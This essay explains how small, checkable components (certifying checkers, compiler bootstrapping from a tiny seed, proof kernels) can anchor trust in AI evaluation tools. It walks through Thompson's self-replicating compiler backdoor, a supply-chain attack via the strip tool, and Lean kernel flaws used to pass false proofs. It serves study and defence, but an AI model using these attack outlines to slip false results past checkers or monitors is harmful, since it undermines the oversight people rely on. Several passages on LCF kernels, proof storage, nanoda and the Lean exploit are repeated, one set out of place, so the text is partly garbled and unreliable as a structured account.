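# Building trust in AI evaluation and oversight tools from small parts that people can check

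## How a small part can vouch for a large one

In an AI evaluation, software runs an AI system on a set of tasks and reports how well the system did. Companies and governments use these tests to judge whether a model is safe to release, and researchers use them to compare models. The testing software is large, changes every few weeks, and includes parts that are AI systems or were written by them. Hardly anyone who relies on its results could read all of it. Computer scientists faced the same problem decades ago with operating systems, compilers and mathematical proofs. They usually responded by trusting a component small enough for a person to inspect, and designing the rest so that a mistake elsewhere could not cause a false result to be accepted as true.

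The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, an open-source framework for testing language models, is a good example of a large evaluation tool. It is a harness, which is software that runs an AI system on test tasks and records what it does. A test in Inspect has a dataset (the tasks and expected answers), a solver (which prompts the model, or runs it as an agent that can use tools) and a scorer (which decides whether the model passed each task). If the model has to run commands, a sandbox isolates them from the rest of the machine. If a correct answer can be worded in many ways, the scorer may be an AI judge, a second language model that grades the first. The final result is a single number, such as 43%.

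One sample test in the UK AI Security Institute's documentation, in which an agent searches a sandboxed computer for a hidden string, takes about twenty lines of code that any programmer can read. But those lines rely on an agent loop, tool code, container software, a log writer and many underlying libraries, and few people have read even most of that code. The AI judge can't be checked by reading, because its behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights. Inspect also offers over 200 ready-made evaluations, and the institute has helped the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the research organisations METR and Apollo Research adopt its sandboxing tools. A fault in the shared code could therefore affect several organisations' results at once.

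Faults in this machinery often leave no visible sign. The preprint *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) describes one in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking of AI agents. One of HAL's benchmarks, TAU-bench Airline, has an agent change flight bookings for a simulated customer. HAL ran nine models under two scaffolds (the software that lets a model call tools and act over many steps), one written for this benchmark, called Tool-Calling, and a general-purpose one called Generalist. On the 41 tasks that involve the airline's database, the Generalist scored 13 points lower. The grader ran only when a conversation formally ended, and the Generalist often closed its conversations without triggering that ending. The software graded 98% of the Tool-Calling runs but only 51% of the Generalist runs, and stored the rest as failures. When Liu applied the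 benchmark's own rule to the ungraded runs, the Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43 and the two scaffolds tied. HAL's maintainers reproduced the error on their own archive and put a notice on the leaderboard.

*Position: Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims* (2026) describes an error in the opposite direction. A harness for AI research tasks recorded every failed script as a success because of a mismatch between the client program and the server. The harness was only 3,700 lines long, which is short for the field.

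In *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 57 harnesses and gave a reason why such errors stay hidden. An ordinary software test passes or fails, but an evaluation usually produces an average, so a fault may appear only as a small shift in the score. Scoring errors made up 8.3% of the 16,560 issues they classified from the harnesses' public trackers. That figure covers only reported problems, and silent errors are the least likely to be reported.

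### What the number depends on

In security engineering, the *trusted computing base* is the set of things that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. A fault anywhere else cannot break the guarantee. The computer scientist Butler Lampson defines the trusted computing base as "everything that security depends on" and advises keeping it small and simple. "Trusted" here means that people have to rely on a component, whether or not it deserves trust. What the trusted computing base includes depends on the guarantee. A guarantee that an agent cannot damage the tester's machine depends on the sandbox but not on the AI judge. A guarantee that 43% is the right score also depends on the judge, the scorer, the code that decides when to call the scorer, the log writer and the operating system. In the HAL case, the scoring rule worked as written, but the code that decided when to apply it was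 faulty.

The term "trusted computing base" comes from work on secure operating systems. *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* (Nibaldi, 1979) used it for the whole of an operating system's access control, before the 1981 paper by John Rushby that histories often credit with the term. A similar idea arose separately in mathematics. From 1967 the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn developed Automath, a formal language in which a person writes out a proof so completely that a program can check each step. The program can be short because it doesn't need to find the proof. Many modern proof assistants (programs for writing and checking formal proofs) keep this design. A small core, the kernel, checks every step, and the much larger set of tools that help people find proofs stays outside the trusted computing base.

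AI evaluators took up these ideas much later. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposed running AI safety benchmarks inside trusted hardware, and *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) specified a trusted computing base for agent evaluation. That base includes the host machine, the operating system, the container software and five BenchShield components, which record evidence and isolate the scoring from the agent, among other things. It excludes the agent, its workspace and most of the code that comes with a task. This is still a lot to trust, since an operating system alone has millions of lines of code, but readers can at least see what it includes.

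### Why a check can cost less than a search

A number is composite if it is a product of two smaller whole numbers. One way to find out whether 8051 is composite is to try dividing it by the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on), which turns up a divisor, 83, on the twenty-third attempt. Another way is to notice that 8051 = 90² − 7², which gives 83 × 97 at once. One multiplication confirms the answer, however the factors were found.

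The gap in difficulty between multiplying and factoring grows quickly with the size of the number. Multiplying two 50-digit primes by the school method takes 2,500 single-digit multiplications. Finding those primes from their product by trying each prime in order takes more than 10⁴⁶ attempts. Better factoring methods need far fewer steps, but every known method for ordinary computers still slows down faster than multiplication as the numbers get longer.

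The pair (83, 97) is a *certificate*, which is extra data delivered with an answer so that a simple program, called a *checker*, can confirm the answer without having to find it. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) describes a checker that takes an input x, an output y and a certificate w, then accepts or rejects them. Here x is 8051, y is "composite" and w is the pair. The *specification* is the exact statement the checker must establish, in this case that x is the product of two whole numbers greater than 1.

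A checker is *sound* if, whenever it accepts (x, y, w), y is a correct answer for x. It is *complete* if every correct answer has some certificate that it accepts. If the programmer forgets to require factors greater than 1, the checker has a *soundness bug* and accepts (1, 8053) as evidence that 8053 is composite, although 8053 is prime. If the programmer instead requires odd factors by mistake, the checker is still sound but is incomplete, because it rejects 14 = 2 × 7. Neither property is much use alone, since a program that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

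The two harness errors are of opposite kinds. HAL's grading lost true successes, while the 3,700-line harness accepted failures. People building a checker usually care most about soundness, because a true result that fails the check can be submitted again. The priorities change in a test for dangerous capabilities, because a solved task recorded as a failure makes the model look safer than it is.

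An answer of "prime" needs a different kind of certificate, because there is no pair of factors to show. For many problems, the negative answer is the harder one to certify. The developers of LEDA, a software library for problems on graphs (networks of points joined by edges), faced this difficulty in the 1990s. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow, 2019) recounts that an early LEDA program wrongly declared some graphs impossible to draw without crossing edges. The developers then rewrote all the library's algorithms to return a certificate with each answer. The new program returns a description of a drawing without crossings if one exists, and otherwise returns a part of the graph that cannot be drawn that way.

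Another LEDA program finds the largest possible *matching*, a set of edges no two of which share an endpoint. How can it prove that no larger matching exists? It gives each point a number as a label, in such a way that every edge either touches a point labelled 1 or joins two points with the same label, 2 or higher. Write n₁ for the number of points labelled 1, n₂ for those labelled 2, and so on. A matching can use each point only once, so it contains at most n₁ edges that touch a point labelled 1, and at most half of n₂, rounded down, among the points labelled 2. Adding up over all labels gives a ceiling for every matching in the graph:

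n₁ + ⌊n₂/2⌋ + ⌊n₃/2⌋ + …

If the proposed matching reaches the upper limit on size, no matching is larger. The program that finds the matching has 330 lines, and its description and proof of correctness fill over 20 pages, while the checker has only about 30 lines.

The developers thought those 30 lines were so simple that they were obviously correct. More than a decade later, researchers trying to prove this formally found that the checker never tests whether the edges of the matching belong to the graph. It would have accepted a list of the right length whose edges came from somewhere else. There is no record of this happening in practice, and the library had served many users for years without a known error in its graph algorithms. Still, a small checker is only easier to inspect carefully, and someone has to do the inspection.

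If the checker is sound, the large program does not need to be part of the trusted computing base. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) states the principle that an error in the untrusted finder can make a check fail but cannot make a false statement pass. The finder can therefore be an AI system of any size and origin.

### Claim, artefact and verdict

Eigner and colleagues also separate three things that are easy to confuse. The *claim* is what an author or tester asserts in words. The *artefact* is what the machine runs, such as a formal theorem, a statistical script or a set of tasks with a scoring rule. The *verdict* is the tool's output, such as "proof accepted" or 43%. A sound tool ensures that the verdict is correct for the artefact. A person or an AI system has translated the claim into the artefact, and the tool cannot check that translation because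 it never receives the claim.

For example, the sentence "The largest value of f(x) = x e⁻ˣ on [0, ∞) is 0.37" is false if 0.37 is an exact value and true if it is rounded, because the maximum is 1/e, or 0.3679 to four places. Lean, a widely used proof assistant, confirmed both results, but only the sentence's author can settle which reading was intended.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) report more consequential cases in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave an AI system a true statement about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 with a faulty proof, which factored it as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for that argument in Lean. The system returned a proof with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it. This showed that the statement was true, but not whether the written proof was right. They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's announced proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations,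 which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the written paper bounds a function using four additional derivatives, while the nearest Lean theorem needs five, which makes it a weaker result. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean check gives no assurance about the written proof, though they do not assert that the proof is wrong.

They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. This result concerns the worst case, and a competent reader can often work out what a particular sentence means, but no program can always detect an unfaithful translation. Eigner and colleagues observe that agreement among several AI systems doesn't confirm that a translation is faithful, because the systems may all misread the claim in the same way.

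The airline benchmark has both gaps. A reader might conclude from the leaderboard that general-purpose agents give up a lot of accuracy. The artefact is a set of tasks with a rule that compares the final database with the correct one. Liu repaired the gap between artefact and verdict, where the rule had not run on half of the conversations. The gap between claim and artefact remains. Some tasks only require looking something up, and the rule passes these whenever the database is unchanged, so an agent that did nothing would pass them too. Most of the Generalist's corrected gain came from these tasks. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) make the general complaint that a score shows that an agent received credit but not that it earned it. Zheng and colleagues likewise caution that their own system does not show that the scoring captures what people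 intended.

### Five ways to use a small part

Factor pairs and formal proofs are the comfortable case, because each answer can carry its own certificate. An AI judge's opinion that a reply was helpful carries none, and neither does an auditor's report that a model shows no sign of deception. Engineers and researchers have therefore put small, inspectable parts to work in five ways:

- They check each answer, so that a large program has to deliver a certificate with every result and a small checker accepts or rejects it.
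- They build the tool from a small seed, a starting program short enough to read by hand, and use each program to produce a somewhat larger one until the full tool exists.
- They record which program ran, by having a hardware component sign a statement of what the machine loaded, which an outsider can compare with published code.
- They sample and correct, which means that people label a modest number of cases themselves and use the labels to estimate and remove the tool's error on all the others.
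- They plant known faults, putting defects in on purpose and counting how many of them the tool finds.

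## A compiler built up from a 357-byte program

People read a checker's source code, but the machine runs a *binary*, the processor instructions that a compiler produces from that source. Hardly anyone can read a large binary. The compiler is also a binary, usually produced by an earlier version of the same compiler. Relying on a 30-line checker therefore also means relying on a compiler with millions of lines and on all the earlier compilers used to produce it. Building up from a small seed program lets a person inspect the start of this chain.

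### Thompson's back door

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, made the danger widely known in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He began with two harmless facts. A program can print an exact copy of its own source code, and a compiler's binary can contain information that is no longer in its source.

His example of the second fact was the vertical tab, a character with the numerical code 11, which C programmers write as \v. The C compiler is itself written in C, so its source can define \v as \v if the compiler translating it already handles \v. The first time, it doesn't, so a programmer writes 11, compiles, installs the new binary and then changes the 11 in the source to \v. The number 11 now appears nowhere in the source, but every later compiler gets it from the compiler that compiled it.

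Thompson's attack uses the same kind of inheritance:

1. The attacker adds code to the compiler's source that recognises the Unix login program. Whenever the compiler translates that program, the added code inserts a back door, so that login accepts a password of the attacker's choice as well as the correct one.
2. The attacker adds a second piece of code, which recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both pieces into it. This requires the self-printing trick, because the code has to reproduce its own text.
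3. The attacker compiles the altered source once and installs the result as the official compiler.
4. The attacker restores the clean source.

From then on, anyone who recompiles the compiler from its clean source gets an infected compiler, and anyone who recompiles the login program from its clean source gets one with the back door. Reviewers can't find the attack by reading the source code of either program.

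The attack takes very little code. In *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, Russ Cox (2023) ran Thompson's original 1975 files, 99 lines of C and a 20-line script, in a simulator of the Unix of that time. The clean compiler was 10,724 bytes and the infected one was 12,918. When the infected compiler compiled clean source, its output was again 12,918 bytes. Thompson had once arranged for another group at Bell Labs to copy the infected compiler. The group noticed something odd only because a bug made the binary grow each time it compiled itself. By Thompson's account, they broke the copying mechanism without finding out what it was.

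### Compiling twice to expose the attack

David A. Wheeler developed a test for such compilers in his doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), starting from a short note that Henry Spencer had posted in 1998. Let A be the suspect compiler's binary, s its published source and T a second compiler. Write c(s, X) for the binary that compiler X produces from s. The simplest version covers a compiler that compiled itself:

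1. Compile s with the second compiler: stage1 = c(s, T).
2. Compile s again, this time with the result: stage2 = c(s, stage1).
3. Compare stage2 with A, bit for bit.

The first result, stage1, differs from A because different compilers choose different machine instructions. But if T translated s correctly, stage1 behaves as s specifies, and so does A if nobody has tampered with it. Two compilers that behave alike produce the same output from the same input, so stage2 should equal c(s, A), which is A. If A contains Thompson's code, stage1 is still free of it because A was not used to build stage1. Stage2 is then clean too, so it does not match A. If an older version with different source built A, the first step compiles that older source instead.

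A may be infected even if it reproduces itself when compiling its own source. Cox's infected compiler passed that check after one extra round. Wheeler still recommends running the check first, as a control, to find out whether the build conditions are right.

The method assumes that T handles the language of s correctly and that the compiler s describes is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. It also assumes that T, the machines and the comparison program contain nothing that interferes with this particular job. T may be slow, and it may even carry an attack aimed at some other program. The defender chooses T, even after the attacker has acted, and can repeat the test with several compilers, so an attacker would have to corrupt all of them in the same way.

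Wheeler proved in formal logic that, under these assumptions, a match means that A corresponds exactly to s. He also proved that an untampered compiler always gives a match under normal conditions, so a mismatch shows that some assumption has failed. The cause may be harmless, as when two of Cox's infected binaries differed at first only because each contained the name of its source file. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small Lisp compiler that he had deliberately corrupted, and it detected the corruption.

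Two compilers are very unlikely to contain the same self-copying back door by accident, because such a back door takes elaborate, deliberate programming. Wheeler accepts that two honest compilers could still share a bug. In an old experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written independently to the same specification fail on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. This seems to count against relying on a second compiler, but the finding is about ordinary bugs, which are much easier to duplicate by accident than a back door.

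A match does not show that the source is harmless. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* gives the example of Microsoft's Visual Studio compiler, which was found in 2016 to be quietly adding data-reporting calls to the programs it built. Wheeler's test would not normally detect that. A match also does not show that the compiler translates correctly, which is the problem verified compilers address.

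### Reproducible builds and a tool that everyone shares

Diverse double-compiling needs *reproducible builds*, in which the same source, tools and instructions produce identical bits on different machines. Developers of many other programs want them too, because outsiders can then check a published binary by rebuilding it and comparing the two. Binaries often include the build time, the directory or the user's name, any of which prevents a match. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) points out that users gain nothing until independent verifiers compare results and package managers act on them, and that very few such verifiers exist.

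Rebuilding with an infected compiler only repeats the infection. *Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix* (2022) says the process then "just reproducibly builds a malicious binary".

Thompson warned that any program that handles other programs could carry his attack. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, using *strip*, a utility that removes unneeded information from finished programs. Developers of NixOS, a version of Linux, build it from a seed of roughly twenty ready-made programs, including strip. Each package build runs an existing copy of strip over the new binaries, including the next copy of strip. One tampered copy in the seed infected 3,790 of the 3,791 command-line programs tested, all but the Firefox browser, whose build doesn't run strip. Every package still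 built correctly, and no functional test failed.

Malka and colleagues argue that diverse double-compiling and reproducible builds both fail to detect this attack. Changing the compiler leaves the same strip tool on both sides of the comparison, and a rebuild from the same seed reproduces the infection exactly. Wheeler's proof still holds, because it assumes that both the environment and the second compiler are trustworthy, and the attack violates the first assumption. But a tester could easily forget that the environment includes strip.

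### From 357 bytes to GCC

A smaller seed leaves fewer places to hide a tampered tool. The developers of GNU Guix, a Linux distribution, have spent years shrinking theirs, which was at first a set of ready-made binaries of about 250 MiB. Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023) announced a graph of more than 22,000 software packages that starts from a single 357-byte program called hex0.

Hex0 converts each pair of hexadecimal (base-16) digits into the byte it represents and skips comments. Its own source uses this format. One line, for example, contains the digits 58 and a comment explaining that this instruction fetches the number of arguments, and hex0 turns the line into a single byte. A person can therefore compare the program with its source byte by byte and look up what each instruction does. Each later program in the chain has readable source, which the earlier programs translate.

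| Program | What it adds | Size or version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| hex0 | Turns hexadecimal digits into bytes | 357 bytes |
| hex1 and hex2 | Labels, which let an instruction refer to another place in the program without a hand-calculated address | |
| M0 | Names for instructions, in place of digits | |
| cc_x86 and M2-Planet | Compilers for small parts of the C language | |
| Mes and MesCC | An interpreter for the language Scheme, and a C compiler that runs on it | About 5,000 lines of C for the interpreter |
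| TinyCC | A more complete C compiler | 0.9.26 with 31 patches; 0.9.27 |
| GCC | The compiler that builds most Linux software | 2.95.3, then later versions up to 4.9.4 |

The programs from hex0 to M2-Planet belong to a project called stage0, and Mes comes next. The route uses very old versions of GCC because newer ones need more software to build. Since version 4.8.0, GCC has required a C++ compiler, and since 2018 the standard GNU C library has required Python. GCC gained support for RISC-V processors only after the switch to C++, so volunteers had to add it to an older version.

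The 22,000-package graph left out some of the software the builds needed. Guix ran the first builds with a 25 MiB binary of Guile, another Scheme interpreter, which is over 70,000 times the size of hex0. The builds also ran on an existing Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The news site LWN included the word "almost" in the title of its report, *The Guix (almost) full-source bootstrap* (2023).

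Nieuwenhuizen (2025), who wrote Mes, reports in *GNU Mes' Full Source Bootstrap fixes "Trusting Trust -- No one can fix this"?* that other projects, Boot2now and Fiwix, now supply a minimal kernel on which the bootstrap can run without a Linux binary. Nieuwenhuizen puts the current hex0 seed for x86 processors at 181 bytes.

That leaves firmware and hardware, which are harder to compare. Two files can be compared bit by bit, but nobody has an equally simple test for whether two chips are the same. Wheeler cites a 2016 demonstration of a sabotaged processor in which the malicious addition can be as small as one logic gate, which a single employee at a chip factory could plant.

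### Whether this answers Thompson

In a mailing-list exchange, Štikonas (2023), in *diverse double-compilation*, argued that the bootstrap makes Wheeler's method unnecessary because a compiler grown from hex0 is already trustworthy, and so is anything it compiles. His correspondent, Simon, replied that the bootstrap still runs on some operating system, firmware and processor, and any of these could interfere. Simon suggested running it on many systems, as different from each other as possible, and comparing the outputs. If the outputs match, either all the systems are sound or all of them inserted the same back door, and a shared back door becomes less likely as the systems become more varied. A tiny seed makes this easier because it can run on many more kinds of machine. Štikonas partly agreed, though he noted that bootstrappers on x86 machines could already start without any operating system.

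Developers had already made a comparison of this kind for Mes. They compiled its C compiler on Guix, Nix and Debian, using three major versions of GCC, and got identical bits each time. Wheeler called this the first publicly acknowledged use of his method by anyone else, but said it raised confidence only to a limited extent because all three systems relied on GCC and shared many other components.

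LWN reader paulj (2024) raised a different objection in *Very cool*. Thompson had concluded that nobody can trust code they did not entirely create themselves, and paulj thought the bootstrap proves his point, since most people lack the skill or time to carry it out. This objection is weaker when the results are reproducible. A person who hasn't run the bootstrap can compare their binary with results that several strangers have published, and then has to trust only that those strangers aren't all wrong or all colluding. Another reader in the same discussion was uneasy about the fixed sequence of old GCC versions and wanted to see several routes lead to the same result.

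The people doing the work make fairly modest claims. Nieuwenhuizen wrote in 2025 that the project "cannot yet fully claim" to have fixed the problem. In *Bootstrapping Is Not Security Paranoia*, Gaigalas (2026) considers a completely pure bootstrap unattainable but values each reduction because it makes a system easier to understand.

Even after a perfect bootstrap, people would still have to review the source code. A person can read 5,000 lines of Mes, but nobody reads all of GCC and 22,000 packages. An attacker can also hide malicious code among the files that come with the source. In 2024, a developer found a back door in the compression software xz. The harmful code was in data files, and the release's build scripts activated it. Running those scripts with an untampered compiler would still have built the back door into the software.

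The defence company Helsing has done related work for Nix, the package manager behind NixOS. *Trusting trust* describes building a compiler and basic build tools from a 256-byte version of hex0, instead of the twenty ready-made programs in the NixOS seed that Malka and colleagues attacked. The company accounted for every byte of the hex0 seed, 84 in headers and 172 in code, and its 121 checks found no failures. Reviewers then checked the next programs, up to the first small C compiler, comparing three separate representations of each early stage. They found no back doors, but they found an instruction with an inaccurate name and early tools that don't detect a missing input file.

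Helsing ran this bootstrap inside a copy of Nix that an inherited compiler had built, and it acknowledges that a back door in that copy could still falsify the result. Rebuilding Nix with the audited tools and comparing the binaries would remove that risk, but the company had not yet done so.

### What an AI evaluation tool would gain

These methods can show that an AI evaluation tool's running binary matches its published source. They would not have caught the airline benchmark's skipped grading or the harness that recorded failed scripts as successes, because both faults were in the tools' own code and a faithful build reproduces them exactly. A tester would also need a record of which binary ran, and trusted hardware can supply one. *Kettle* (2026) proposes signed records of the build itself, because one non-reproducible component is enough to prevent a bit-for-bit match.

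Inspect, like much AI software, is a Python package. If a package contains only Python, users install readable source, but they need to know whether it matches the public repository. Sometimes it doesn't, as when attackers hijacked the automated release process of ultralytics, a widely used image-recognition package, and added a cryptocurrency miner to the published files.

Dietrich and White (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, tested how often outsiders can make this comparison. From 12,180 releases of popular Python packages, they kept the 10,449 without compiled parts. Two automated tools, macaron and oss-rebuild, rebuilt 68.0% and 56.5% of these. Only 15.4% of macaron's rebuilds and 19.1% of oss-rebuild's matched the published package byte for byte. Many mismatches were harmless, such as a different version of the packaging tool. When Dietrich and White ignored harmless differences and counted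 only rebuilds from matching source, the rates rose to 60.2% and 78.9%. Both tools failed on recent releases of LiteLLM, a library that lets a program call models from many companies.

These figures describe popular Python packages in general. There appears to be no public record of a widely used AI evaluation framework being built reproducibly, let alone from a small seed. Such a build would also have to include the Python interpreter, the container software and the compiled numerical libraries, which are the kind of component that Dietrich and White left out. It would not cover an AI judge's weights, because there is no source code to check them against.

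Paulson (2017), in *Computational Logic*, describes how users of such a system can build proofs with their own code without compromising correctness. The system makes "theorem" a protected data type, and only a few functions in the kernel can create theorems. Each function applies one rule of logic. For example, one takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". A tactic can call these functions in any order, but the programming language prevents it from making a theorem in any other way. The system doesn't need to store the steps of a proof, which saved scarce memory on early computers.

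De Bruijn's design, which began with Automath, stores the whole proof as data, so anyone can write another program to check it. In a pure LCF system, someone who doubts a theorem has to rerun the tactics in the same software, and so must also trust that software's compiler. The disadvantage of storing proofs is their size. Lean stores them, and the export of Mathlib, its users' library of formal mathematics, takes up 5.9 GB.

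The kernels are small by comparison. HOL Light, a proof assistant in the LCF tradition, has a kernel of a few hundred lines. Lean's logic has more built into it, so its official kernel has thousands of lines of C++. Nanoda, an independent Lean checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, has under 5,000 lines. One person can read that much code, but it is far longer than LEDA's 30-line matching checker, and even that turned out to have a bug.

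A metaprogram can skip the front end and send a definition directly to the kernel. If the kernel accepted a definition containing a nonsensical expression, an attacker could use it to make the kernel treat a value of one type as a value of another, and from there derive False. In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) used the bug to prove 0 = 1 with no axioms and the kernel's strictest setting on. The published attack also padded two expressions until their hashes (short numerical fingerprints) were identical, which defeated the kernel's memory of earlier checks. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844*, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, classes the hash matching as a technique for reaching the flaw, not its cause.

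Nanoda did check the expression that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug. An expression that takes a component out of a value also names the type that the value should have, and nanoda never verified that name. Jeremy Chen had already reported this bug, and it was fixed a week before the Lean bug was reported. Kumar's proof used an expression that the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted, and put it in the one place that Lean's kernel didn't check.

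## The Lean proof checker and the false proofs of 2026

A reproducible build shows which program is running, but not whether its answers are correct. For mathematical proofs, people can check correctness too, because a proof written out in full is a certificate that a small program can check. Mathematicians relied heavily on such checks in 2026, as AI systems produced proofs too long for anyone to read. That summer, people working with AI systems found several ways to get false proofs past Lean's kernel, the small program that checks Lean proofs.

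### How a kernel checks a proof

In Lean, every expression has a *type*, which is the kind of thing it is. For example, the number 5 has the type "natural number". Lean also treats a mathematical statement as a type, and a proof of the statement as an expression of that type. Suppose h is a proof of "P and Q". Then h.1 is a proof of P, h.2 is a proof of Q, and the pair ⟨h.2, h.1⟩ is a proof of "Q and P". The kernel checks the pair by working out its type and comparing that with the statement. If someone writes ⟨h.1, h.2⟩ by mistake, the type is "P and Q", so the kernel rejects the proof.

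People rarely write these expressions by hand. They use *tactics*, programs that search for a proof of whatever remains to be shown, or they ask a language model to write the proof. Tactics and models may guess, take shortcuts or contain bugs. The kernel receives only the finished expression, so a bad tactic normally just wastes some of its user's time.

A proof may also depend on *axioms*, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean uses three standard ones. A command lists the axioms a theorem depends on, and the list includes an extra axiom if the author left a gap with the placeholder "sorry".

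In the 1970s, the British computer scientist Robin Milner pioneered a way to protect a kernel from other people's code, in a system called LCF. *Computational Logic* (Paulson, 2017) describes how this approach lets users build proofs with their own code without compromising correctness. "Theorem" is a protected data type that only a few functions in the kernel can create. Each function applies one rule of logic. For example, one takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". A tactic can call these functions in any order, but the programming language prevents it from making a theorem in any other way. The system doesn't need to store the steps of a proof, so it saved scarce memory on early computers.

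De Bruijn's design, which began with Automath, stores the whole proof as data, so anyone can write another program to check it. In a pure LCF system, someone who doubts a theorem has to rerun the tactics in the same software, and so has to trust that software's compiler as well. The disadvantage of storing proofs is their size. Lean stores them, and the export of Mathlib, its users' library of formal mathematics, takes up 5.9 GB.

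The kernels are small by comparison. HOL Light, a proof assistant in the LCF tradition, has a kernel of a few hundred lines. Lean's logic has more built into it, so its official kernel has thousands of lines of C++. Nanoda, an independent Lean checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, has under 5,000. One person can read that much code, but even LEDA's matching checker, which is only 30 lines long, turned out to have a bug.

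### Checking a proof from a stranger

When a mathematician compiles a Lean file, the kernel runs in the same process as the tactics. Lean lets authors write *metaprograms*, which run during compilation and construct definitions and proofs. A malicious metaprogram can interfere with the memory it shares with the kernel, so successful compilation is weak evidence that the proofs in a stranger's file are valid.

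Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for such files. The person checking the proof supplies a short file that contains only the statement and imports only libraries they trust. Comparator compiles the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports it as plain data, which can't run code. It then confirms that the submitted theorem has exactly the required statement and uses only permitted axioms, and gives the data to a kernel in a separate process. The person has to read the statement but not the proof.

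Comparator therefore helps confirm that a proof establishes what its author claims. For example, an author can't quietly redefine "prime" and prove something easier. But comparator takes the supplied statement as given, so it won't catch a badly worded one. It also depends on the kernel that does the final check.

### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1. Starting from 6, repeating this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and nobody has proved or refuted it.

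On 25 July 2026 the computer scientist Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance. It had no gaps marked "sorry" and depended on no axioms, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of *False*, a statement that no consistent system can prove and that implies every other statement. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, posted a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report. This account comes from de Moura's postmortem of 1 August, which skybrian excerpted at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

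The bug concerned *inductive types*, which an author defines by listing the ways to build their members. For example, a list of numbers is either empty or a number followed by another list of numbers. "List" works for any kind of item, and that kind is its *parameter*. A type is *nested* if its members can contain collections of other members of that type, as a folder on a computer can contain a list of folders.

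To check the definition of a folder, the kernel first creates an auxiliary type, a special-purpose "list of folders" with the parameter filled in, and then checks that type. Suppose an author defines a kind of list with a second parameter that nothing in the list uses, called a *phantom* parameter. Because nothing uses it, the parameter disappears when the kernel creates the auxiliary type, along with whatever expression the author supplied for it. The kernel never checked that expression, which could be nonsense, such as "the first component of 5".

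Ordinary users could not trigger this by accident, because Lean's front end (the part that reads source files) checks the expression before it reaches the kernel. But a metaprogram can skip the front end and send a definition directly to the kernel. An attacker could use a nonsensical expression inside an accepted definition to make the kernel treat a value of one type as a value of another, and then derive False. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) uses the bug to prove 0 = 1 with no axioms and with the fullest kernel checking switched on. The published attack also padded two expressions until their hashes (short numerical fingerprints) matched, which defeated the kernel's cache of earlier checks. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844*, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, classes the hash matching as a way to reach the flaw, not as its cause.

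Nanoda checked the expression that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug. An expression that takes a component out of a value also names the type that the value should have, and nanoda never verified that name. Jeremy Chen had already reported this bug, and it was fixed a week before the Lean bug was reported. Kumar's proof used the one place that Lean's kernel never checked to hold an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted before the fix.

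Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had come across the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that both bugs were found at about the same time because models strong enough to find them had become available.

Lean 4.32.2, dated 28 July, included the fix. Brossard stated in an advisory on 2 August that no stable release contained it, but Lutra Security also lists 4.32.2 as unaffected. Comparator offered no protection on its own, because the bad definition survived the export and the kernel used at the end had the same bug. In the notes for version 4.32.2 (2026), Lean's developers therefore urged people who check possibly malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

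The bug came to light through a claimed refutation of the Collatz conjecture. Mathematicians know the conjecture well and were bound to examine the claim. A false lemma on an obscure topic could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### Eight faults in a month

Lean's developers fixed several other soundness bugs that summer, and their release notes list some of them more than once. The notes for 4.33.0 repeat the fixes from 4.32.1 and 4.32.2 and add three. The notes for 4.34.0 list "three soundness issues" that 4.33.1 had already fixed. The developers fixed eight separate faults between 22 July and 21 August, but the notes list thirteen if repeats are counted.

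| First fixed in | Fault | Would another check have stopped it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.32.1 (22 July) | Some definitions could contain a variable that nothing had introduced | Yes, comparator |
| 4.32.2 (28 July) | The kernel skipped expressions supplied for phantom parameters | Not comparator alone; yes with an up-to-date nanoda |
| 4.33.0 (10 August) | A fault in the system that divides Lean code into modules | Yes, comparator |
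| 4.33.0 | The kernel failed to recognise some types as possible propositions | Not comparator alone; yes with an external checker such as nanoda |
| 4.33.0 | An author could choose names that clashed with the kernel's internal names | Yes, comparator |
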